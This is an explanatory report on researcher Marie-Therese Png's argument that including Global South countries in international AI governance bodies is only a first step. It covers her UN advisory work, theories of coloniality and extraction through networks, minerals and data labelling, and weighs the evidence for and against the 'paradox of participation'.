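# Marie-Therese Png on the Global South in International AI Governance

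## Who Marie-Therese Png is and where the views are on record

Marie-Therese Png is a doctoral researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute who writes about how governments, companies and international bodies make the rules for artificial intelligence. Png argues that giving poorer and formerly colonised countries a place on the bodies that write those rules is only a first step. The same governments and companies can still set the agenda, make the decisions and control the money after new members join, so Png wants those powers redistributed too.

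AI governance includes national laws, technical standards, ethics guidelines and international agreements. Richer countries have had the larger role in writing them. In 2019, Anna Jobin and two colleagues reviewed the world's AI ethics guidelines and found that Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia were under-represented. *Decolonial AI* (Mohamed, Png and Isaac, 2020) took up this finding as part of a wider argument about power. Since then, the United Nations and other international bodies have promised more "inclusive" governance, and Png's later work is about what that promise leaves out.

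### Career

According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Marie-Therese Png* profile, Png began the doctorate in October 2018 and is still working on it. An older profile from the institute adds that Png studies part time. The subject of the doctorate seems to have changed. International Curators Forum's *Marie-Therese Png*, an undated biography from an arts organisation, gives it as AI governance and coloniality (roughly, the inequalities that outlast colonial rule), while the current Oxford profile gives it as the supply chains of the AI industry. Png previously took a degree in human sciences at Oxford and a Harvard master's on the cognition of racial prejudice, and has done community organising with the group Black in AI and with Rhodes Must Fall Oxford, a campaign against the university's colonial legacy.

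An author note in Boston Review, an American political and literary magazine, describes Png as a former technology policy adviser at the UN Secretary-General's High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation. Both Oxford profiles describe Png as a technology adviser in New York who led the design and setup of the Secretary-General's digital cooperation office, with a special focus on low- and middle-income states. Png may have worked for the panel and then on the office that came out of it, but none of the biographies gives dates. The role was over by July 2020, when VentureBeat's *DeepMind researchers propose rebuilding the AI industry on a base of anticolonialism* mentioned it as a past one. The older Oxford profile describes the special focus as the "strategic representation" of poorer states, so Png had worked on getting those states represented before arguing in print that representation falls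 short.

Png has also worked for the industry. VentureBeat mentions an internship with the ethics team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The older Oxford profile also lists consulting for DeepMind and a post as social impact adviser to Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models. The only industry tie in the current profile is a past position as a Google DeepMind Scholar. A reader could see these ties as a conflict of interest or as a source of inside knowledge. Despite them, Png (2022), in *At the Tensions of South and North*, names Google among the companies whose hold on internet infrastructure keeps poorer countries dependent.

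### The High-level Panel and the office that followed it

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, set up the High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation in July 2018. Melinda Gates, the philanthropist, and Jack Ma, co-founder of the Chinese internet company Alibaba, chaired it, and its members came from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Guterres wanted the panel, which had no power to make binding decisions, to propose how those groups could work together on digital technology, including AI.

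The panel's report, *The Age of Digital Interdependence*, came out in June 2019. The panel recommended that every adult have affordable access to digital networks by 2030, and that regional and global help desks advise governments that lack expertise. It said that people should remain accountable for what autonomous systems do and that machines should not make life-and-death decisions. It also asked Guterres to consult on new arrangements for international cooperation and suggested a UN technology envoy.

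Guterres replied in June 2020 with a *Roadmap for Digital Cooperation*, in which he promised to appoint the envoy. The Office of the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology opened the next year, and Png treats it as the digital cooperation office renamed. In September 2024 UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital policy in which they also called for an international scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance. At the start of 2025 the envoy's office became the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies.

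In the 2022 paper, Png lists the digital cooperation office among the initiatives that have adopted an inclusive approach, along with the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich economies), the UN's cultural agency UNESCO and the World Economic Forum. Png then concludes that inclusive initiatives have so far failed to find adequate methods for correcting imbalances of power. This criticism therefore covers an office that Png helped to design. However, Png supports it with published scholarship and does not describe what happened inside the UN, so the paper has no special authority as an insider's account.

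### Global South, Global North and coloniality

The Global South ordinarily means economically disadvantaged countries, and the Global North means rich and stable ones. Png starts with these definitions and adds one from the scholar Anne Garland Mahler, in which the Global South is wherever the world economy harms people. This definition can place a poor district of a rich country in the South and a wealthy elite in a poor country in the North. Png uses it in the 2022 paper, which includes the use of predictive policing (software that forecasts crime) in New Orleans among the concerns of the Global South.

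The two senses refer to different people, so a proposal for "the Global South" can mean different things depending on which sense it uses. The Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries at the UN, can speak for the South in the first sense, but it has no mandate from anyone in New Orleans. It may not speak for a minority within one of its own member states either, and Png accepts that governments and their citizens often want different things.

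Png keeps the term anyway because it helps people with a shared grievance act together, though it hides how much they differ. Southern countries have different political regimes, levels of development, ideologies and interests, which Png sees as a real limit on joint action. Opinion on AI ranges from hope that it will let poor countries leapfrog stages of development to fear of a new colonialism built on data. Png also warns against assuming that North and South must want opposite things.

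Png uses "Global North" primarily for the states of Western Europe and North America, along with the companies, standards bodies and military research funders that lead the discussion of AI. China is harder to classify. Its technology companies compete with the American ones, and its government helps to set technical standards that other countries then adopt. It also has a large presence in poorer countries through the Digital Silk Road, the technology arm of its Belt and Road investment programme. Some scholars see neocolonialism in that programme, while others see a workable alternative to Western domination, given China's own history of invasion by Western powers. Png leaves the question open, and as a result the paper uses the term inconsistently. Png says when defining terms that China blurs the line between North and South, but groups it with Western Europe and North America when describing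 who controls technical standards or whose definition of harm is taken seriously.

Coloniality connects the other ideas. Mohamed and colleagues describe historical colonialism as taking territory, exploiting land and labour, and controlling a society directly. They use the historian Sabelo Ndlovu-Gatsheni's definition of coloniality as "what survives colonialism", and take from the Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano a list of the areas in which it survives: authority, the economy, gender and sexuality, and knowledge. Png uses the concept in much the same way in 2022 and applies it to international law, arguing that colonial powers shaped many of the legal concepts that global AI rules would be based on.

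If coloniality outlasts the end of empire, political independence alone does not remove it. Mohamed and colleagues therefore distinguish territorial decolonisation, the end of colonial rule, from structural decolonisation, the attempt to undo colonial patterns in economics, language and thought. They describe several versions of structural decolonisation. One is to reject imitation of the West and put other traditions at the centre. A milder version is to keep existing knowledge and make room for alternatives beside it. Another is to examine science from the position of the people at its margins and ask who gains from it and who has no voice. A university could adopt the milder version by adding courses, while the first would require it to reconsider the foundations of its subjects.

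To identify coloniality, Mohamed and colleagues look for structural inequalities that can be historically placed as a continuation of colonial ones. This test is loose, because it is much easier to show that a modern practice resembles a colonial one than to show that colonial rule caused it. Some cases do have evidence of a causal link. The paper cites economic research that connects present inequality in former colonies with what the colonisers did there. *The problems AI has today go back centuries* (2020), an MIT Technology Review article reposted by cybertechmag, describes a link for data labelling, the low-paid work of tagging the examples that AI systems learn from. It reports that American and British companies send this work to the Philippines, Kenya and India, whose cheap, English-speaking workforces it traces to colonial history. The comparison between modern software trials in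 Africa and medical experiments in British colonies relies more on resemblance.

The three authors acknowledge some of the theory's weaknesses. They warn that pairs such as "North and South" or "powerful and oppressed" can oversimplify people's actual lives, and they list sweeping narratives of injustice and "speaking for the oppressed" as pitfalls.

### The record

Png's views on AI governance are on record in three published texts, two of them co-written, and in a few remarks to journalists. The earliest public trace is a one-day symposium that the Oxford Internet Institute's Digital Ethics Lab held on 10 December 2019 on how ethical questions about technology look from different cultures. Aggarwal and Floridi (2020), in *Intercultural Digital Ethics at the OII*, name Png as one of its four organisers. The announcement, the Oxford Internet Institute's *Intercultural Digital Ethics Symposium*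 (2019), lists sessions on digital labour and on "ethics dumping", the export of harmful or unethical practices to places with weaker protections, as well as a keynote on decolonising AI. It names no speakers, so the symposium is evidence of little beyond Png's interests at the time.

*Decolonial AI* followed in July 2020 in the journal *Philosophy & Technology*, in a special issue edited by Nikita Aggarwal, another of the symposium's organisers. Png's co-authors, Shakir Mohamed and William Isaac, were research scientists at DeepMind. *Decolonial AI* is a conceptual paper that applies existing theory to cases other people had documented, and the authors collected no data. They sort the harms of AI into oppression, exploitation and dispossession, and aim their remedies mainly at people who build AI. A note on the first page credits all three with equal contributions, so readers can't attribute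 any particular idea in the paper to Png. Aggarwal and Floridi describe all three as "of Google DeepMind", but the paper places Png at Oxford.

The paper drew a good deal of attention. RealKM's *Decolonial AI* (2021) reports that the paper came 87th in the 2020 list from Altmetric, a company that tracks how often people discuss and share research. The press coverage includes the only spoken remarks by Png on record. In Engadget's *DeepMind and Oxford University researchers on how to 'decolonize' AI*, Png says the authors want "a proper ceding of power", and asks how anyone can reduce racial bias in technology without understanding the colonial history behind it. Asked what a decolonial AI would look like, Png is unsure, and calls decolonising the existing world the more pressing task.

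In a reporter's paraphrase from the MIT Technology Review article, as reproduced by cybertechmag, Png believes that technology has no "unintended consequences", only the consequences of blind spots in organisations that lack diverse representation. Taken alone, this suggests that better representation would solve much of the problem, which is close to the view Png argued against two years later. But the remark is not good evidence of a change of mind, because the wording is the journalist's and Png was talking to Engadget about ceding power in the same month.

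In 2021 the same three authors published an opinion essay for general readers in Boston Review, replying to the economist Daron Acemoglu, who had argued for redirecting AI towards shared prosperity. They agree with his aim but object to measuring prosperity by productivity, and want dignity, rights and political community to count as well. They also call for outside audits of AI systems and higher standards for collecting data. They warn that companies may relabel ordinary data work as "participation" without giving communities any power, which became a theme of Png's later work.

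*At the Tensions of South and North* is the main source for Png's own position and the only one of the three texts that Png wrote alone. Png published it at the 2022 Seoul meeting of FAccT, a computing conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. It is a twelve-page synthesis of other people's scholarship, with no interviews or fieldwork, and much of its force comes from bringing together writers whom AI policy specialists seldom cite. Png addresses a different readership from that of the joint 2020 paper: people who work on AI governance, trade law, intellectual property, technical standards and human rights. The paradox of participation, the idea that inclusion can grow while harm continues, first appears in Png's work here, as do three proposed roles for the Global South. Some of the material is older, such as the account of software trials in Kenya and Nigeria, which Png carries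 over from the 2020 paper with a citation.

The only known sources from after 2022 are the biographies, which give Png's posts and interests but contain no arguments. There is no known recording or transcript of a talk or podcast by Png, and no known article, interview or news item from 2023 to 2026 in which Png discusses AI governance. Png may well have spoken or written on the subject in that time. But there is no known comment from Png on the AI bodies the UN has created since 2025, so anyone who applies the 2022 argument to them is going beyond what Png is known to have said.

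## What Png means by extraction between North and South

In Png's work, extraction means taking data, labour or minerals from a population while most of the value goes elsewhere. The idea comes from the joint 2020 paper's classification of harms into algorithmic oppression, algorithmic exploitation and algorithmic dispossession. *Decolonizing AI*, a 2021 Boston Review essay by the same three authors, gives a shorter version.

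### Oppression, exploitation and dispossession

Algorithmic oppression is the unjust privileging of one social group over another through automated, data-driven systems. The essay's main examples are facial recognition and predictive policing, which often rely on data that leave people out or reflect past injustice. Mohamed and colleagues gave a more concrete example in 2020, an American program that used past health spending as a sign of need when picking patients for extra medical care. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white ones, so the program turned Black patients down more often.

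Algorithmic exploitation means taking unfair advantage of people to build or improve AI for the industry's benefit. The essay's example is data labelling. Companies outsource this work to places with weak labour law, and the researchers who use the data rarely see the workers.

Algorithmic dispossession is the concentration of power, assets and rights in the hands of a minority. For example, a moderation system that flags queer slang as toxic takes away a group's means of expression. Rule-making is another example. The 2020 paper compares AI ethics guidance with climate policy, which it says the Global North has largely shaped, after gaining most from centuries of economic policies that changed the climate. A country can be dispossessed without giving up any data or minerals, because it has less power to protect itself when outsiders decide whom the rules protect and who enforces them. The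 paper cites the 2019 G20 summit, where India, Indonesia and South Africa refused to sign a declaration on data flows because they did not see their priorities in it. Their refusal shows that large developing countries can stay out of rules they dislike, though smaller ones may find this harder.

The three categories overlap. The 2020 paper treats software that flags queer slang as oppression, and the 2021 paper treats it as dispossession. A single system can do both, so the terms are more useful for noticing harms than for sorting them.

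### Networks and data

In the 2022 paper, Png draws on Pollicy, a Ugandan research institute that has mapped "digital extractivism" in practices including cheap digital labour, data collection and digital lending. Most of the paper's evidence concerns four channels: networks and data, minerals and energy, data labelling, and the testing of unfinished software.

In the network channel, American technology companies and large carriers gain from the data and fees that internet users and providers in poorer countries supply. Png relies on *GAFA's information infrastructure distribution*, Rosa and Hauge's study of where Google, Amazon, Facebook and Apple let other networks connect to theirs. *Big Tech's Dominance and Transnational Infrastructure*, a teaching case by Alwadi, Rosa and Hauge, explains the mechanism most clearly.

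Apple and Google keep copies of their content, such as phone updates, on servers in data centres around the world. An internet provider near one of these servers can connect to it directly and exchange traffic without paying a third party, but a provider with no server within reach has to pay a larger network to carry its users' requests, sometimes to another country. Its costs are then higher than those of a similar firm in a richer country, which can affect its customers' prices and service. Its users' data also travels abroad, where the technology company can earn money from it.

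Rosa and Hauge found a public connection point in about 38% of Northern countries and 16% of Southern ones. Africa had 27 points and North America had 209, although Africa's population was more than twice as large. National income per person explained the pattern better than population did. These figures are now out of date, and they leave out private connections, which the companies sometimes arrange with a country's leading provider. Such a deal helps that provider's customers but can hurt its smaller competitors.

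Png reports that more than twice as many Southern as Northern countries had no connection point. This comparison overstates the contrast, because there are more Southern countries and, by the study's percentages, 62% of Northern countries had none either. The extra cost and the flow of data are separate problems. A server in Senegal, which had no public point, would make access cheaper for Senegalese providers, but the company that owned the server could still collect the data and keep the revenue.

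Png therefore considers ownership as important as access. The 2022 paper reports that non-African telecoms companies own most of Africa's submarine cables, fibre networks and data centres, and that many African states keep sensitive population data on servers abroad, for instance in Ireland. Patents increase this dependence because high licence fees make it expensive to adapt foreign technology to local conditions.

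Newer evidence on ownership mostly supports Png. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) collected public reports, up to late 2024, on 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but these made up 48% of the total investment value. By the same measure, domestic companies operated 11% and Chinese companies 5%. The researchers could not identify an operator for another 36%, so the domestic share may be much higher. They also point out that American and Chinese law can compel companies to hand over data wherever they store it, so a foreign government may still have power over a data centre on a country's own soil.

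However, that sample includes Europe, where American operators are also common, so some of the dependent countries are Northern and much of the dependence is on the United States. China plays a larger part in Africa than Png's focus on Google, Amazon, Facebook and Apple suggests. According to the Oxford School of Global and Area Studies' *Rethinking Digital Sovereignty*, Chinese firms lead in building and financing the continent's digital infrastructure, while American firms are expanding in cables and cloud computing. African firms such as MTN and Safaricom run phone and internet services but depend on foreign equipment.

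Africa also has very little computing capacity. Wolfenden (2026), in *Africa's Data Centre Capacity Lags Global Growth Despite Surge in Investment*, puts its share of the world's data centre capacity at under 1%. For AI computing alone, an analyst in The Guardian Nigeria's *African infrastructure boom fails to close global 'compute' gap* estimates about 0.2%. Both figures are rough, and they measure where the machines are, not who controls them. Hung, Adan and colleagues (2026), in *Financing Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure*, argue that policy debates still treat computing power as a technical input and overlook investment and ownership, much as Png argued four years earlier.

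### Minerals and energy

Mining regions supply metals, land and water and bear much of the pollution, while hardware makers and AI companies benefit. According to a European Parliament report that Png cites, mining nickel, cobalt and graphite for lithium-ion batteries has already damaged the environment, and AI will probably increase demand. Png also points to AI companies' investments in smelters and mining concessions, and to the tools that Microsoft, Google and Amazon have supplied to oil and gas producers. The harms to people that Png lists include violence by states and mining companies against indigenous communities.

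This evidence supports the claim that producing AI hardware does material damage, but it doesn't show how much of the damage comes from AI. The European report is about batteries commonly found in electric cars and smartphones, which would be in demand even without AI. Policy discussions had tended to ignore the material damage from AI hardware altogether.

### Data labelling and testing

Platforms such as Samasource, CrowdFlower and Amazon Mechanical Turk supply AI developers with cheap training data by contracting labellers, often in the Global South. Png cites reports that employers have withheld pay and denied workers safe conditions, with the worst effects in countries where labour law offers little protection. Png gives no wage figures in 2022, nor does the joint paper from 2020.

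There is much less recent evidence on this channel than on infrastructure. *Workshop on the Geopolitics of Critical Minerals and the AI Supply Chain* (Carayannis, Kane and colleagues, 2025) reports a discussion in which participants said that workers in the Global South do a substantial part of data labelling and cleaning, while the benefits and control often move North. Png is one of the report's four authors, so this is not independent support. The report contains no figures on pay or conditions, and it is unclear whether labellers are better or worse off than in 2022.

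In software testing, a company tries an early version of its product on people with weak legal protection, who supply data and bear the risk, and then has a better product to sell elsewhere. Png's main example is Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that worked on elections in Nigeria in 2015 and Kenya in 2017. Mohamed and colleagues say it chose these countries partly for their weak data protection laws and meant to use the tools later in American and British elections. Only the Nigerian case fits this sequence, because Kenya's 2017 vote came after the 2016 US presidential election, in which Cambridge Analytica had already worked for Donald Trump's campaign.

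Other examples take place within one country. The American company Palantir tested predictive policing in New Orleans without public approval, and Black residents were subjected to most of the surveillance. The 2020 paper adds an example from New Zealand, where the government first aimed a predictive child welfare system at Māori families. These cases fit Png's wider sense of "Global South", but they provide little evidence about trade between rich and poor states.

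### The "Fourth Industrial Revolution"

The World Economic Forum popularised the phrase "Fourth Industrial Revolution" for a wave of new technologies that includes AI. Png discusses a forecast often cited alongside it, that AI will add around $13 trillion to world output by 2030. Png accepts that some Southern economies may benefit, but expects most of the money to go to those who already have the companies, patents and infrastructure. Sociologists call this a "Matthew effect", in which an early advantage brings further advantages.

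According to Png, the first industrial revolution used labour, knowledge and raw materials from European colonies, which colonial administrations held by force and through unequal laws. In Png's account, later revolutions built on the inequality of the earlier ones as well as their machines. Data labelling and software testing are the modern examples. The terms "fourth industrial revolution" and "Global South" therefore both have colonial histories, which people who use them usually don't mention.

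This is a good reason to distrust forecasts that give only a total, but it is a less complete account of who will gain from AI. South Korea and Taiwan were Japanese colonies and now make many of the world's advanced chips. Their rise doesn't refute Png's claim about most former colonies, but it does show that countries with a colonial past can fare very differently.

### The turn to supply chains

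Minerals take up only a few paragraphs of the 2022 paper, but Png has since made them a central subject. The older Oxford Internet Institute profile describes a doctorate that combines technology justice, environmental justice and decoloniality. It also mentions a background in ecology and a programme on AI and sustainability that Png developed at the London School of Economics. A later biography from Data & Society, an American research institute, describes work on infrastructure and "resource justice". It also describes Png's strategic role in the Green Screen Coalition, a network concerned with technology and the environment, building alliances in places such as Taiwan, Malaysia, Brazil and Chile. The biographies show a change of focus but are not evidence that Png's opinions about coloniality have changed.

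By June 2025, Png had spent about a year researching minerals with Alondra Nelson and Tatiana Carayannis at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. According to the institute's *AI and Geopolitics* page, which does not carry Png's byline, the project starts from the premise that discussions of AI's value chain usually stop at data, chips and cloud computing. Including minerals, water and land makes the Global South an indispensable contributor to AI, whereas the usual account presents it as waiting to receive the technology.

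The workshop that Carayannis and colleagues describe came out of this research. Apart from the biographies, their report is the only known text from after 2022 with Png's name on it. It summarises what participants said without naming the speakers or claiming that they agreed, so it can't be read as a statement of Png's views. Participants had only limited data on which minerals AI uses. Drawing on experience in the Democratic Republic of Congo, they said that mining already has plenty of rules and standards but lacks the means to enforce them. Several thought that countries gain real leverage only when they refine and process minerals as well as mine them.

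### Objections to the colonial comparison

Mohamed and colleagues acknowledge that labelling work brings people an income, but they call the case complicated because the work can offer flexible hours and economic development along with low pay and few safeguards. Png also said in 2022 that the labelling companies provide jobs. But a job can improve someone's life and still be unfair. A worker whose employer withholds wages has a complaint even if the alternative was unemployment. It is harder to judge an employer who pays on time and above the local rate. If exploitation means a large gap between the worker's pay and the company's profit, much ordinary outsourcing counts. If it means unpaid or unsafe work, enforcing labour law would deal with much of it. Png doesn't choose between these standards, though the amount of work that counts as exploitation depends heavily on which one is used.

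Southern governments may also want the systems they import. One workshop participant argued that elite politics and the hope of benefits would shape how these governments deal with AI. Building at home is also expensive, and the Institute for Security Studies, an African think tank, warns of added debt in *Data centre investments are a gamble for Africa*. Png's work suggests two replies. Governments and citizens often want different things, so a signed contract does not prove that the public gains. Imported systems can also fail, as when software trained on North American traffic or health data is used in Africa or Central America. Still, a purchase from abroad is weak evidence of extraction by itself. Who holds the data under the contract and whether the buyer can change supplier would be better evidence.

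The word "colonial" may also obscure the differences between wrongs such as unpaid wages, racial bias, high connection fees and polluted water. These have different causes, and a competition regulator can do little about most of them. Some workshop participants noted that land grabs and labour exploitation are much older than AI and would probably continue if AI development slowed. Data Ethics Club, an informal reading group that discussed the 2020 paper in March 2024, found the theory so broad that it could be hard to apply to a specific case, though members also thought its breadth helped people see connections.

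A related objection is that historical colonialism involved brutal physical violence and the taking of data does not. Mollema (2024), in *Decolonial AI as Disenclosure*, replies that states use AI to locate, classify and imprison people, which recalls colonial policing. This is a fair answer for surveillance, but it does not cover connection fees or low-paid data labelling. Calling those practices colonial requires evidence of a causal link with colonial rule.

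Mollema also criticises the 2020 paper, though sympathetically. Mohamed, Png and Isaac had proposed "reverse tutelage", in which people at the margins teach AI developers how to build and use the technology. Mollema sees a risk that this repeats an old story of Western generosity, with the North "allowing" the South to take part. He would keep the idea but include marginalised groups inside rich countries, and make it a continuing exchange between those who dominate AI and anyone it affects. He would also widen the aim of decolonising AI to removing the political, ecological and intellectual barriers that AI creates or strengthens, including its dependence on extracted resources. None of the 2020 paper's main cases was a mine or data centre, a gap that Png's later research has begun to fill.

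## Why Png regards inclusion as only a first step

Inclusive AI governance is the effort by international bodies to have under-represented countries and groups help make AI rules. Png attributes its popularity to advocates for the Global South inside high-level forums, to Jobin's review of ethics guidelines, and to a wider loss of confidence in global institutions. Europe and North America accounted for 58% of the AI frameworks in an inventory that Png consulted in early 2021, and Africa accounted for 1.4%.

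By 2022 Png could name six initiatives that had taken the inclusive approach. They were the UN office that Png had helped to design, the OECD, UNESCO, the World Economic Forum, the Global Partnership on AI (a group of governments that worked with Canada's International Development Research Centre) and the IEEE (an engineers' association that writes technical standards). Png discusses them as a group, though inclusion means something different in each. A government can hold a seat and a vote at UNESCO, while the World Economic Forum is a private body that chooses whom to invite. The IEEE's members are individual engineers, who don't represent their countries.

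Some of these bodies had few members from the Global South. In *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*, written shortly before the UK's AI Safety Summit of 2023, Sumaya Nur Adan names the members usually counted as Southern. They made up four of the OECD's 38 members and five of the Global Partnership's 29.

### The paradox of participation

In what Png calls the paradox of participation, a body can include people in proportion to their numbers while the harms to them continue and control of resources, agendas and decisions stays with those who already held it. Inclusion is then only a matter of procedure and numbers, or of publicity.

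The phrase comes from development studies. Png cites several writers for it, the earliest being Frances Cleaver in *Paradoxes of Participation* (1999). Cleaver had researched how villagers in sub-Saharan Africa manage water, and saw little evidence that participation in development projects improved the lives of the most vulnerable people in the long run. She saw some small-scale evidence that it made projects more efficient, but the claim that it empowered people rested largely on conviction.

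In several of Cleaver's cases, people make decisions outside the formal committee. In one Tanzanian village, a project was setting up new water user groups, although villagers already managed their water through savings clubs, women's clubs and the local administration. Cleaver concluded that putting vulnerable people on committees does not necessarily end their exclusion, because it often leaves the wider causes untouched. Counting who speaks can also understate participation. At public meetings in Tanzania, fewer women than men spoke, but the women had chosen and briefed their speakers beforehand, while the men spoke for themselves.

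Cleaver did not reject participation, and her cases were village water schemes, which are very different from international bodies. A village committee depends on somebody else's project, whereas a state can refuse to sign, as India, Indonesia and South Africa did at the 2019 G20 summit. Marjo Lindroth and Heidi Sinevaara-Niskanen call the inclusion of indigenous people in global climate governance a "violence of care". Their work is a closer precedent, but Png gives it only a sentence.

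Cleaver's account of how a word loses its radical meaning applies better. "Empowerment" once meant changing law, property rights and social institutions, but after development agencies adopted the word, it came to mean individuals making the most of a project. Png describes something similar with *gatopardismo*, a term from the Bolivian sociologist Silvia Rivera Cusicanqui for promising revolutionary change while altering existing power only on the surface.

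### From exclusion to structural reform

Png places inclusion on a scale that runs from ostracisation through exclusion, co-option and inclusion to integration. Png writes that critics of the existing order would add structural reform, dismantling and alterity. The paper does not define most of these terms. Co-option ordinarily means bringing outsiders into an institution to neutralise them, and alterity means otherness, here presumably building something different outside existing institutions. Png defines structural reform as the redistribution of resources, agenda-setting and decision-making power, and calls it the purpose of inclusion. Inclusion itself is the first positive step away from exclusion, and most of the change still has to follow.

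The part of the scale up to integration comes from Raffaele Marchetti's E-IR textbook chapter, *Global Civil Society*, but Png's version differs from his. Marchetti writes about charities, unions and campaign groups, not states. His scale runs from ostracisation to co-optation, which he equates with full integration into the political system. Png puts co-option below inclusion and integration above it. On Marchetti's scale, a group that moves further inside an institution risks losing its independence, because it needs money and recognition and the institution can favour groups that already agree with it, whereas on Png's scale the same group seems to be making progress.

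### The argument step by step

Png makes the argument across several parts of the 2022 paper and doesn't number its steps. Put in order, it is roughly this:

1. Nobody can define the harms of AI adequately without the people who bear them.
2. International bodies have added Southern participants while the same governments and companies kept control of agendas, decisions and money.
3. The international law behind any global AI rules still carries colonial assumptions.
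4. Inclusion alone will therefore not change who suffers the harm.

Southern governments can gain seats on a body without gaining control of its work. Suppose an international AI council has 40 seats and raises the number held by Southern governments from 5 to 20. Its secretariat still drafts the agenda, and a few Northern donors still choose which work to fund. The Southern members want a study of pay in data labelling, but the secretariat proposes five studies of other subjects and the donors fund three. The council spends the year on those three, so the pay study isn't done, even though Southern governments hold half the seats and nobody has broken a rule.

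The new members now hold 20 of the 40 votes, so they can block any proposal that needs a majority if they all vote together. But they can't get their own subject discussed. Suppose the council keeps the same 40 members but lets any ten of them add a topic and pays for studies from a common budget. This is the kind of change that Png means by structural reform.

### How the position developed

Png's diagnosis predates the 2022 paper. In 2020 Png, Mohamed and a third co-author quoted an article about gene editing in which Sheila Jasanoff and Benjamin Hurlbut asked "who sits at the table", which concerns drop out and what imbalances of power shape the debate. The three were therefore already concerned with more than attendance. They also warned of "predatory inclusion", or inclusion on terms that harm the people who accept it. For this idea, Png later cited Keeanga-Yamahtta Taylor's history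 of banks, the property industry and Black home ownership in the United States.

But their remedies for governance were modest. They wanted international processes to represent the interests of poorer countries, and they offered policymakers decolonial theory as a way to question who holds power. They also pointed out that the international organisations helping poorer countries with AI policy are themselves in the centres of power, and mainly asked those organisations to reflect on this.

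The 2021 essay in Boston Review also warned about participation in name only, but its warning was limited to machine learning projects. Besides outside audits, it mainly called for better research practice and documentation, and it proposed no change to international bodies.

In 2022 Png called for restructuring the governance process itself. The paper's conclusion recommends analyzing the history behind present inequalities of power, having governance bodies work out roles together with Southern participants, and adopting procedures that guard against the paradox of participation. The remedy had changed much more than the diagnosis since the earlier texts, but those were joint work for a different readership, so it is hard to tell whether Png's own opinion changed.

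### How well the evidence supports it

Png's best-supported claim is that affected people must help define harm. She draws on Payal Arora, who argues that technology companies' idea of privacy rests too heavily on evidence from white, middle-class people in the West. Such evidence can miss, for example, that South Africa's Smart ID reminds some citizens of the Population Registration Act, which the apartheid government used to segregate people by race.

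Png goes further and says that people at the sites of harm are the ones who understand the solutions in practice. This claim is too strong, because researchers with access to the data uncovered the bias in the American health program that turned down Black patients, and an individual patient could hardly have detected it. Giving a government a seat also doesn't necessarily include the people who suffer the harm, since Png thinks governments and citizens often disagree.

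There is much less evidence that bodies have added Southern members without giving up control. Png offers no study of votes, agendas or budgets in any of the six initiatives. The paper lists subjects that were not yet on global AI agendas, such as mineral supply chains and workers' rights. The list is relevant, but it doesn't show that Southern members proposed these subjects and were overruled. The OECD and the Global Partnership had few Southern members, so the subjects could be missing there because Southern countries were excluded, which more seats might fix.

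Png also cites evidence that Southern states have had real influence. The international relations scholars Thomas Weiss and Eric Helleiner dispute the belief that these states contributed little to global norms or to the founding of the UN. Southern governments resisted Western values they did not want, blocked lopsided proposals and put forward their own frameworks. Png might answer that they won this influence through resistance and coalitions, which the paper stresses, rather than by accepting invitations. Still, they won some of it inside unequal institutions, which suggests that seats can be worth more than the paradox implies.

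Marchetti finds similarly mixed results for civil society. In 2007, campaigners helped win a UN General Assembly resolution for a moratorium on executions, and he finds that global institutions have become measurably more open, partly because of civil society groups. But he calls the groups' overall impact modest and says the gains have mostly followed agendas from Northern states. Even where a body reserves seats for these groups, as the UN's Committee on World Food Security does, they mainly advise.

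Newer evidence is also mixed. In February 2026 India hosted the AI Impact Summit, the first in its series held in the Global South. South Centre's *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026) credits the summit with putting Southern concerns at the core of its discussions. The South Centre is an organisation of developing countries and so likely to be sympathetic, but the case does suggest that a Southern host can influence the agenda. It doesn't show that a host can also influence decisions or funding. Many countries have not yet reached even the first step of inclusion. In Devex's *Mind the AI gap*, Claire Melamed of the United Nations Foundation says that over 100 countries are still outside the forums where governments discuss AI, such as the G7 and G20.

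In a March 2026 statement to the UN's Global Dialogue, the digital rights group Paradigm Initiative asked for resources so that Southern civil society can take part in AI governance (CADE, *Paradigm Initiative calls for Global South role in AI governance dialogue*, 2026). Png made much the same demand four years earlier, objecting that global AI initiatives often expect civil society groups to contribute to consultations unpaid.

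Png's claim about law comes from Third World Approaches to International Law, a movement of legal scholars that includes Antony Anghie. These scholars hold that concepts in international law took shape under formal colonial rule and still affect practice. A rule can therefore be lawful and long established and still be unfair. Noopur Raval, Amba Kak and Alejandro Calcaño, whom Png quotes, argue that colonial legacies also shaped the national legal frameworks of former colonies. They argue that the resulting struggles, together with dependence on foreign companies, have made data governance there unreliable and contested.

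However, Png doesn't show how any specific treaty or doctrine would lead to a particular AI harm. Without that, a rule's colonial origin is weak evidence about its present effect. For example, Png quotes a warning about the "violent roots" of sovereignty, but Southern governments also rely on sovereignty when they demand control over their own data. Png also says that Southern states and campaigners have long shaped international law. The paper's remedy is legal pluralism, which would draw on Hindu, Muslim, African and Chinese law as well as Western traditions. Png also mentions a proposal to replace universal standards with comparable ones, but doesn't say how regulators would settle a conflict between traditions.

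Even if Png is right about harm, control and law, it follows only that inclusion is not enough to change who bears the harm. Inclusion may still achieve a good deal, because new members can use their seats to win control of agendas and budgets later. Calling inclusion "only the first step" is consistent with this. Png's harsher suggestion that inclusion is often virtue signalling would need evidence from inside the governance bodies.

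### Rival views of inclusion

Adan explains why many policymakers in developed countries prefer small forums. A few similar countries can agree faster. The few countries that host the leading AI companies could reduce much of the global risk by themselves. Rules that start in a small group can also spread. For example, a plan for a global minimum tax began in the OECD and G20 and later took in more than 130 countries.

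Png doesn't directly answer the objection about speed. In the 2022 paper, Png quotes a criticism that inclusive governance is vague about how hard it is to reach consensus, but doesn't respond to it. There is more of an answer to the idea that only a few countries matter. The developer's home country probably has most of the power to act on a dangerous new model, but much of the power to act on unpaid wages or polluted water lies with the countries where people label the data or mine the minerals. Png insists that those countries already shape AI. Mohamed and colleagues saw the spread of rules as a danger, because poorer countries could end up with guidelines that don't suit their needs.

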